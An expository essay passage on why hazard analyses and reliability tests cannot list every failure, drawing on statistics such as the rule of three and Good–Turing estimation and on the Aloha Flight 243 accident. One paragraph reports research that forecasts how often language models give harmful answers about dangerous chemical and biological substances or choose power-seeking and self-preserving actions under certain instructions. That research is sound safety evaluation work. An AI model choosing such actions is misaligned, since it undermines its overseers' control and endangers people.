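Early attempts to automate HAZOP often produced poor results. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, report that only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios from one program were correct and useful. Large language models are more flexible. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. They found that ChatGPT could be inadequate without human intervention, but might outperform human experts if the process was carefully designed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own, though newer models may do better.

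*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool in which a language model lists the controllers and their actions. For every action, the software creates an entry for each of STPA's four types of unsafe action, and the language model must either describe a danger or explain why that type does not apply. This guarantees that no type is skipped for any listed action. But if the language model leaves out the maintenance worker who can bypass the crane's controller, the software creates no entries for that worker, and the form still looks complete.

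Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts do not show how many real hazards the models missed. Like the British auditors, the researchers found it difficult to match hazards across lists. An early version of the tool reported complete disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words worked better, but for most kinds of entry it still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a method that compared meanings.

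A better test, suggested by the fertilizer plant case, is to give the model only the information available before an accident and see whether it identifies the cause. The model may have seen the accident report during training, so the test should use accidents that became public after its training.

### Completeness relative to a description

Pasman and Rogers hold that a HAZOP cannot guarantee that the team has reviewed every possibility, but analysts can prove a more limited kind of completeness. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) recommends listing all the objects in a system, their properties and the relations between them. The analysts then show that they have considered every hazard that this vocabulary can express, and afterwards look for phenomena it does not cover.

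A simple description of the crane might have four properties with two values each. The load is within the limit or above it, the sensor is accurate or reads low, the hoist is running or stopped, and the sag is within the clearance or beyond it. This gives 16 combinations, few enough to examine one by one. One of them is a permitted load, an accurate sensor, a running hoist and too much sag, which is what happens at 12 tonnes. A complete list therefore includes the failure, but the engineers may still dismiss it as impossible because the formula predicts only 12 millimetres of sag. To avoid this, they would have to record the formula as their reason for ruling out the failure and check the evidence for the formula.

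Ladkin gives an example in which a more systematic list helped. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that a hazard analysis in one of Leveson's books was incomplete. Jan Sanders applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that both earlier analyses had missed.

This kind of completeness leaves out anything the vocabulary cannot express. The crane's 16 combinations do not include wind. Adding it as a fifth property, either calm or strong, would double the number to 32, but nothing in the original 16 indicates that wind is missing. The vocabulary is itself a system model and can be misspecified, sometimes because it lacks a concept that nobody has developed yet.

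More often, someone has the concept but is not involved in the analysis. At a natural gas well in MacGregor's study, the HAZOP team listed hail and forest fires, which were missing from the competing method's much longer list. MacGregor notes that people who work at a site usually identify such hazards from their experience there.

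## What testing can say about failures not yet seen

A hazard analysis covers only the dangers that someone on the team can describe, while a test can also reveal failures that nobody expected. But testers also need to know how much risk remains when the tests reveal no failures, or when they reveal some kinds of failure and miss others.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of its other uses. The chance of n uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find how large p could plausibly be after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

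$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher than the bound, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. If 1,500 patients take a new drug and none has a seizure, the bound is one in 500. A single seizure would raise it to about one in 316.

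The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that emerge only after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. After a trial with 1,500 patients, a reaction that affects one person in a million would be assigned a frequency of one in 500.

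### Three billion hours

A commonly quoted limit for critical systems in civil aviation is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is not extravagant. A system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

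By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would reduce this to 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that requirement, testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

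A Bayesian analysis gives much the same answer. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours. An observer with an earlier opinion can start from a higher figure, but testing adds little to it, so almost all of the confidence has to come from something other than the test. In a simple version of their model, an observer whose median forecast is 999,000 hours to the first failure would raise it to 1,000,000 after 1,000 failure-free hours.

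### Extrapolating from debugging

Testers usually fix each fault they find and then keep testing, so failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it, which might seem to avoid the long wait.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure probability roughly fourfold, so 23 fixes would be enough to meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight. But rarer faults take longer to find. At ten inputs per second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data.

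Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so later fixes remove less of the risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run to gain confidence that it hasn't.

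### Writing the program three times

Engineers protect against worn-out hardware by installing spares. The equivalent for software is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. This system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the probability of this is about

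$$3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in a million by testing, then calculate the system's failure rate by multiplication. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours.

But this depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the chance of a failure in any given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. To demonstrate independence directly, the engineers would have to show that the rate of joint failures was as low as the target for the whole system, so they would still need to run the original test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, even though they would be more than 300 times as frequent as independence implies.

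In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every development team, much as some hazards are hard for every team of analysts to find. They report that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

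### Other grounds for confidence

If a structure withstands a load above its working limit, engineers can infer that it will withstand lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini note that this inference relies on continuity, which software usually lacks. A program may handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them.

A good record with similar products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no earlier opinion should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which is also a system model and can be wrong.

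Designers can instead avoid depending on such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 test demands without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and a test of that size is feasible.

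Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and concluded that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more tests, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the outputs can recognize a wrong one. If there is a 1% chance that the checking program overlooks some kind of failure, more simulated runs will not reduce that chance. The review also rejects the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to the 1993 paper. How much engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

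### The Good–Turing estimate

When tests do produce failures, they provide information about the kinds of failure that have not appeared. The total probability of these unseen kinds is called the unseen probability, or missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose that s kinds of event appear exactly once in n observations. If one observation is set aside at random, the probability that its kind is missing from the other n − 1 is s/n. The probability that the next observation will be of an unseen kind should therefore be about s/n.

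The algebra confirms this. If p(x) is the probability of kind x, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is $\sum_x n\,p(x)(1-p(x))^{n-1}$. Dividing by n gives

$$E\left[\frac{s}{n}\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the expected unseen probability after n − 1 observations, because $(1-p(x))^{n-1}$ is the chance that kind x has not yet appeared.

For example, suppose a company's cranes have had 200 faults in 10,000 lifts:

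| Kind of fault | Times seen |
| --- | --- |
| Worn gear | 85 |
| Overheated motor | 60 |
| Dragging brake | 34 |
| Frayed cable | 15 |
| Six other kinds | 1 each |

Here s is 6, so the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%. Since 2% of lifts have a fault, about 0.06% of lifts should produce a new kind of fault. Unlike capture–recapture, this method does not estimate how many kinds remain. The 3% could come from one unseen kind or from thousands, and the estimate does not show how serious they are.

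*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that, in large samples, the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the true probabilities. For the cranes, putting the observed counts into the paper's formula gives a typical error of about 1.2 percentage points.

If every kind of fault seen so far has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but unseen kinds may remain. A kind that causes 1.5% of faults has about a 5% chance of not appearing among the first 200.

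### An upper bound only on average

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas proposed s/n as a guide to when software is ready for release. They count each report from a trial user as an observation and each distinct bug as a kind. They call s/n a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user will meet a bug the trial missed.

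This is true of the average. The unseen probability can only shrink as observations accumulate, and s/n matches its expected value one observation earlier, so on average s/n is slightly too high. But a developer has only one sample. In the paper's simulation, 20 bugs were equally common:

| Observations | Average s/n | Average unseen probability | Samples in which s/n was high enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
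| 25 | 0.293 | 0.277 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 89% |

With 25 observations, s/n understated the risk in 47% of samples. The 89% in the last row is high mainly because every bug had already appeared in about that share of samples, so any estimate would have been high enough. When a bug was missing, the unseen probability was at least 5%. For s/n to reach 5%, five bugs would have to appear exactly once, and on average only 0.6 did. So s/n was too low in almost every sample where a bug was missing. A developer who needs a real upper bound has to add a margin for sampling error, and the paper mentions existing formulas for this.

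The method also needs a record of every time a user meets a bug. If a company's bug tracker lists each bug only once, s equals n and the estimate is always 100%. The estimate applies only to the version that people tested. If a crash at the login screen stops 30% of users, fixing it lets them reach parts of the program they could not test before, so the developers need new reports for a new estimate.

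### Why rare events require an assumption

An error of one percentage point is tolerable if the total probability of unseen failures is 10%, but not if it is one in a million. For rare events, the error has to be small relative to the true value. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can guarantee this for every distribution, however large the sample.

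The proof uses pairs of event types, each pair half as probable as the one before. Within a pair, one type has three-quarters of the probability and the other has a quarter, but nobody knows which is which. Suppose a sample contains one type from some pair, both types from every earlier pair, and nothing rarer. If the half-seen pair has total probability q, all the rarer pairs together also have probability q. The unseen probability is therefore 1.25q if the missing type is the rarer of its pair and 1.75q if it is the more common. Both cases can produce the same data, so any estimate is wrong in at least one of them. With more observations, the same problem arises at a rarer pair.

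The theorem guarantees an error of at least about one part in 10,000, which is tiny, but Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest error that can be guaranteed. The practical difficulty is easier to see in the Good–Turing estimate, s/n. If each kind is half as probable as the one before, the expected value of s, the number of kinds seen exactly once, stays at about 1.4 however large the sample. Since s will often be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the estimate will often be wrong by a large factor.

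The estimate works much better when the tail is heavy, with so many rare kinds that new ones keep appearing, as words do in a language. The number of kinds seen once then keeps growing, and the relative error shrinks. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the impossibility and restates a condition of this kind under which Good–Turing succeeds.

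An analyst can also assume a specific shape for the tail. If each kind of failure is less probable than the last by a constant ratio, the analyst can estimate that ratio from the common kinds and use it to calculate the probabilities of the rarer ones. But data on common failures may not show whether the ratio holds for rare ones, so the assumed shape is another part of the model that may be misspecified.

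### Situations with too little data

A system may also be unreliable in situations that its developers have seen only once or twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of situations observed fewer than a chosen number of times. With a threshold of five, the estimate is about 95% both for recordings from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis.

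The paper presents this as a Good–Turing method, but its published figures use the observed frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero. The hospital's 95% figure means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a main diagnosis that appeared at most four times in the data.

The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the situations. In a public data set of sensor recordings, they first distinguished 14 activities, then added the sensor's tilt to get 44 situations, and then the intensity of movement to get 78. Blind-spot mass rose even though the recordings were the same. The matching 95% figures from two unrelated fields are therefore weak evidence of a general pattern.

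A low count also does not mean that a system will perform badly. A system that is 90% accurate overall and 99% accurate in the well-covered 5% of cases is still about 89.5% accurate in the other 95%. Blind-spot mass is more useful for deciding where to collect data. In one data set, walking met a threshold of 150 recordings, but forward and backward falls did not.

### When the tests do not resemble use

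These calculations all assume that the tests are a random sample of the conditions of use. A million successful lifts below 10 tonnes would give the engineers no evidence of how the beam behaves at 12 tonnes.

Tests can also include the same conditions as actual use but in different proportions. Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 test trips without a failure, three of them in snow. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. The robot then moves to a city where 10% of trips are in snow. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in snow, so the robot could fail on more than 6% of its trips in the new city. Testers who know the new proportions can correct for them, but only for the conditions they thought to record. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability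 in another.

Even records from real use can mislead if they leave out details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. An assessor states a few prior beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the monitor meets its accuracy target, and calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the log.

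The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. After one failure, an assessor with the vague log can regain 95% confidence if enough failure-free decisions follow, but an assessor with the same beliefs and a detailed log may never regain it. Those beliefs allow that an accurate monitor might fail only by missing dangers, and a single false alarm rules out such a monitor. The vague log doesn't show whether the failure was a false alarm, so the assessor using it ends up too confident despite trying to be cautious.

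The extreme result disappears if the assessor also assumes a minimum rate for each kind of failure. The analysis assumes stable conditions of use and correctly identified failures, so it does not cover tests that differ from real use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries before its users send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that larger scale by getting more information from each test. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer if asked repeatedly, rather than recording only whether one answer was harmful. This lets them measure risk even for queries that haven't yet produced a harmful answer.

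Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only the riskiest one in n queries reaches or exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, the researchers assume that for large n

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extrapolate. If k is about 0.3, each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent:

| Number of queries | Harm probability of the riskiest query | Source |
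| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The main experiments used Claude models from 2024 and queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest.

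The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, even though 72% of forecasts were within one, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. But even tiny probabilities matter over many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one such answer is over 99% likely.

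The researchers also asked whether instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of five percentage points for individual questions. The error rose to 14 points for questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

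This method avoids the huge samples that the rule of three requires by assuming that the risk keeps rising along the same curve. Some assumption about the tail is unavoidable, because Mossel and Ohannessian's theorem also covers continuous measurements like these. The experiments support the same-curve assumption for samples up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but going from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

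Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution. People trying to misuse a model may change their queries when their first attempts fail, and other users may find new uses for it. The researchers suggest continuing to measure the riskiest queries after release and updating the forecast, which would make it less vulnerable to such changes.

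## Why some errors cannot be listed in advance

Forecasts like these estimate how often failures will occur or how likely the worst ones are, but they do not identify failures that nobody has thought of. Arguments from probability theory, economics and the history of science suggest that no method can list every such failure in advance, though the arguments differ in how much they prove.

### The hypothesis that the list is incomplete

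A probability model divides a total probability of 1 among the possibilities it lists, which leaves none for any it omits, such as a coin landing on its edge. The obvious remedy is to add what philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the listed hypotheses is true.

In the 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony pointed out that the catch-all makes no definite predictions. Bayes' rule needs a prediction from every hypothesis. If H₁ to Hₖ are the listed hypotheses, C is the catch-all and E is the evidence, then

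$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{\sum_i P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i) + P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}$$

and nothing determines P(E | C). Suppose engineers investigating a jammed crane give a motor fault and a dragging brake 45% each, and leave 10% for the catch-all. They then find an odd scratch on the rail. A motor fault would leave such a scratch 2% of the time and a dragging brake 1% of the time.

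| Chance of a scratch if the cause is unlisted | Motor | Brake | Catch-all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 1% | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| 10% | 38% | 19% | 43% |
| 100% | 8% | 4% | 88% |

Some unlisted causes would always leave a scratch and others never would, so the engineers have no basis for choosing a row. But a motor fault is twice as likely as a brake fault in every row. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1990 that scientists compare listed hypotheses only with one another, because the catch-all cancels out of the comparison. This preserves the ranking, but the engineers still can't say whether a motor fault is probable or improbable.

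Engineers can still assign a probability to a catch-all for unlisted causes. If one in ten past investigations ended with a cause that was not on the original list, 10% is a sensible starting figure. Engineers can also estimate how often the crane jams for any reason, which covers causes they have never thought of. But the catch-all gives no indication of where to look. Rules for revising beliefs after a discovery, such as reverse Bayesianism, apply only once someone has made the discovery.

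### A theorem about unawareness

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, examined the usual way in which economists describe what a person knows. The modeller lists every state the world could be in and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. Let K(E) be the states in which the person knows E, and U(E) the states in which the person is unaware of E, meaning that E is not in their mind at all. The paper imposes three conditions:

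1. Someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it: $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$.
2. Nobody knows that they are unaware of E: $K(U(E)) = \varnothing$.
3. Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it: $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$.

Each sounds reasonable, but together they leave no room for unawareness. Suppose an engineer has never thought of wind. By condition 3, the engineer is unaware of this unawareness. Condition 1 then implies that the engineer does not know that they do not know about it. But condition 2 makes "the engineer does not know about it" true in every state. So the engineer fails to know something that is true in every state:

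$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega)$$

Here Ω is the set of all states. Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, which makes the last set empty, so nobody is unaware of anything. Assuming instead that people know whatever follows from what they know helps very little, because a person who is unaware of one thing then knows nothing.

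*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) avoids the result by replacing the single list of states with several lists, some with a richer vocabulary than others. "Either it is windy or it is not" is true in every state whose vocabulary includes wind. An engineer whose list has no word for wind does not know this, so the last step of the proof fails. The model satisfies versions of all three conditions and still allows people to be unaware of some things while knowing others.

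The theorem therefore applies to one kind of model, and economists have since built better ones. But whoever writes the richer list must already have the concept of wind. An outside auditor could use such a model to describe what the crane's engineers have missed, although the engineers could not use it to discover the omission themselves.

### Alternatives that scientists did not conceive

Neither argument shows how often real lists leave out something important. Scientists frequently support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the historical record that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time and were accepted by later scientists.

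Several of Stanford's examples concern heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form matching parts in the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. August Weismann later proposed a theory of that kind, but assumed that the material is divided as an embryo grows, so that a muscle cell receives only the part for muscle. According to Stanford, Weismann overlooked the possibility that each cell keeps all of the material and uses only part of it.

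One reply is that such examples are old. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of it dates from the last 60. *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (Fahrbach, 2011) argues that the most successful theories have been stable during this period. Stanford has countered that peer review and competition for grants may discourage scientists from exploring unorthodox ideas, so they may do more research without considering a wider range of ideas. Stanford's examples also don't show how often lists turn out to be incomplete, because nobody has counted the complete ones.

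Anjan Chakravartty gives a different reply in *What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You* (2008), which is that later theories tend to keep the parts of earlier ones that made them successful. This reply matters more to engineers because they can often work safely with a false theory. The sociologist John Downer notes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that Newton's mechanics would have served engineers as well as Einstein's until at least the middle of the twentieth century. An overlooked alternative theory is dangerous only if it changes something a system depends on.

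### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost about 18 feet of the upper part of its cabin at 24,000 feet. The escaping air swept a flight attendant overboard, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed the aircraft on Maui.

Engineers had two reasons to think this could not happen. First, although an aircraft's skin stretches each time the cabin is pressurized and develops fatigue cracks over thousands of flights, they expected these cracks to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. Second, if a crack did break through, metal bands called tear straps, spaced 10 inches apart, were supposed to redirect it so that a small flap of skin would open and release the air safely. Downer explains that the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, based on an estimate of the damage a broken engine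 blade might do.

Boeing had tested both beliefs. Its engineers drove pairs of blades, each at least a foot wide, through pressurized panels. The panels often tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches, according to Maclin's account of the company's tests, *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure*. The engineers also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the intended number of flights, and found no major cracks. In fatigue tests of an earlier aircraft, the 707, small cracks at neighbouring rivets had joined up, and the skin had still flapped open safely. In the 1980s Boeing tested part of a retired 737 that had made 59,000 flights, and it flapped open too.

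The accident probably began at a joint where two skin panels overlapped by about three inches. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Boeing 737-200* explains that on early 737s, glue was meant to carry the load across these joints. But the glue was hard to apply, and some areas never stuck. Moisture entered the gaps, corrosion widened them, and the load shifted to the rivets. Stress concentrated at the edges of the rivet holes, so small cracks formed at many neighbouring holes.

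Such cracks are hard to see and can suddenly join into a long one. The NTSB investigated the Flight 243 accident, and its letter *Safety Recommendation* (1989) concludes that cracks probably joined this way and kept the tear straps, some of which may have come unglued, from working. The investigators had to infer this from the rest of the aircraft and from similar ones, because searchers never recovered the missing section.

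The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 60% of the 150,000 simulated in the test. But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and tested in a dry laboratory, while the aircraft was 19 years old and flew in salty air. The testers had treated the number of flights as the main cause of fatigue and left out age, corrosion and poor glue.

The belief that the skin would flap open safely also made the error harder to discover. When the industry introduced extra inspections for ageing aircraft, the planners left out this part of the skin because they thought any serious damage to it would be obvious. They therefore had no reason to collect the data that would have shown they were wrong.

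After the accident, Boeing built new test rigs and tested joints with small saw cuts at the rivet holes. A joint that had flapped open safely without the cuts now failed suddenly once a crack reached about 20 inches. Maclin cautions that there may have been more cuts than is realistic, but the result still showed that inspectors had to find cracks before they joined up.

The FAA also changed its policy to require airlines to modify older aircraft at a set age or number of flights, instead of waiting for an inspection to reveal damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989). A later rule required manufacturers to show through full-scale tests that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within an aircraft's intended life.

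Engineers knew how the cracks joined up, but not all the places where this could happen. In 1998 a Delta technician working nearby happened to notice cracks in the skin of a Boeing 727. They were part of a 20-inch crack that had formed the same way, in an area where mandatory inspections had not yet taken effect.

### Accidents caused by reasonable beliefs

Downer calls Flight 243 an "epistemic accident", meaning one caused by a belief about a technology that proved false, even though people had good reasons to hold it beforehand. He contrasts such accidents with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several minor faults combine by chance in a complex system. A normal accident is unlikely to happen again in the same way, and engineers learn little from it about the parts involved. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until someone corrects the belief, and engineers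 learn something new from it. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer 2019) points out that any number of factors might affect a test's result, but testers can control only a few. They have to decide which factors matter using the same kind of theory that the test is supposed to check. For example, Boeing's engineers expected engine blades to cause the largest ruptures, so they tested the aircraft skin with blades.

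Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist, even if Flight 243 was not one, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain. This makes epistemic accidents very likely across a large number of systems, but not certain, since all the false beliefs that have caused accidents so far could have been poorly founded. The argument also doesn't show how common epistemic accidents are, and Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, have other causes.

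Some errors that cannot be listed in advance can still be found before they cause an accident. Downer describes a bacterium that a German company had engineered to turn crop waste into alcohol. The initial safety tests used sterile soil. Researchers in Oregon then tried it in soil that contained living microbes, and the wheat growing there died within two weeks. The Oregon team found the problem by making a different assumption about what mattered, though people still dispute how much danger there was.

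### Warnings and hindsight

Many accidents that people called unforeseeable were preceded by warnings. The sociologist Barry Turner noticed this in the 1970s and described disasters as "failures of foresight". Flight 243 fits this pattern. Airlines had reported corrosion in the glued joints since 1970, and Boeing abandoned the design in 1972. By 1987 airlines had found fatigue cracks at four of the joints, and Boeing recommended inspecting all of them.

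The FAA required the inspections at only two joints, partly because of the amount of work involved. The joint that failed on Aloha Flight 243 was the mirror image of one where cracks had already appeared, and Aloha had found a 7.5-inch crack in the same joint on another 737. A passenger boarding Flight 243 saw a crack in the skin but did not mention it to the crew.

Aloha's inspection schedule made matters worse because it was set in flight hours, while fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights. The airline carried out major checks every 15,000 flight hours, compared with the 20,000 that Boeing recommended. But Aloha's flights averaged only 24 minutes, so its aircraft made about twice as many flights per flight hour as Boeing had assumed. They therefore made about one and a half times as many flights between checks as Boeing's schedule was meant to allow.

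Boeing's later data suggest that in a joint whose glue had failed completely, a crack took about 18,000 flights to grow from detectable size to joining up with other cracks. At this aircraft's average rate of flying, 18,000 flights would take less than four years, but a full cycle of checks took eight.

Downer replies that the warnings are clear only in retrospect, because engineers see many irregularities that never lead to an accident. This view had some support at the time. Aloha's president said the cracks had not been detectable and other airlines had found similar ones. One of the NTSB's five members dissented from its main finding, which blamed Aloha's maintenance, and wanted to spread responsibility across the industry. But in another joint on the same aircraft, the NTSB found many cracks that were well within the range of the standard electronic inspection. Aloha was supposed to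 have inspected that joint the year before.

A fair assessment has to count the warnings that were not followed by disaster. If 1,000 aircraft have corroded joints and only one breaks apart, corrosion is a weak predictor of disaster. But a weak predictor can still justify a cheap precaution, and choosing one here did not require hindsight, because Boeing had already recommended inspecting every joint.

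Hindsight can also make an accident seem less foreseeable than it was. Nobody could have predicted that this joint would fail on this flight, but the inspectors only had to expect that joints with failed glue might crack.

How reasonable a belief was also depends on when people held it. Downer suggests that the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima was partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when engineers designed the plant, but concedes in a footnote that the defences may not have reflected the best science available by 2011. Similarly, trusting the 737's glued joints was much more reasonable in 1969 than in 1987.

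### What a systems approach could have caught

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020), the creator of STPA, rejects the idea that safety engineers believe they can foresee everything. Leveson reports that in 40 years of work, she never met an engineer who believed this, and notes that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". Leveson instead proposes treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the organizations that run it, as aerospace and defence engineers have done since the 1950s.

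For Flight 243, this would have meant examining the aircraft and also how the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator learned about its condition. Boeing had evaluated Aloha's maintenance and noted the "deteriorated condition" of some of its older 737s, but it preferred to discuss the findings only with the airline, and the FAA's inspector did not see them. An analyst could have spotted this missing feedback without knowing how cracks join up, and could also have asked how anyone would find out if cracks were growing faster than expected.

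With better feedback, the FAA would have known that the aircraft were corroding, but someone would still have had to realize that the corrosion could make the tear straps ineffective. The FAA's case study concludes that the joints' history was widely known but that people did not fully understand its implications.

The facts behind the accident therefore fall into different categories:

| Fact | Position before the accident |
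| --- | --- |
| How a badly glued joint would behave after 19 years in salty air | Nobody could have known when the aircraft was new |
| The glue was failing and the joints were corroding | Boeing knew by the early 1970s |
| Several joints were developing fatigue cracks | Boeing, the FAA and Aloha knew by 1987 |
| This aircraft had detectable cracks in at least one joint | A proper inspection would have found them |
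| Small cracks at many rivets could prevent safe flapping | A test with added cracks could have found this |
| The exact flight on which the joint would fail | Nobody could have known |

The fifth row is the hardest to judge. The test needed only a saw and a pressurized panel, but someone had to think it worth doing, and the natural cracks in the 707 and the retired 737 had not prevented safe flapping. Engineers had already considered the danger of many small cracks and dismissed it on the basis of evidence. Flight 243 is therefore a better example of a known possibility that people had misjudged than of one that nobody had conceived, and a longer list of hazards might not have helped.

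### Knowing that something is missing

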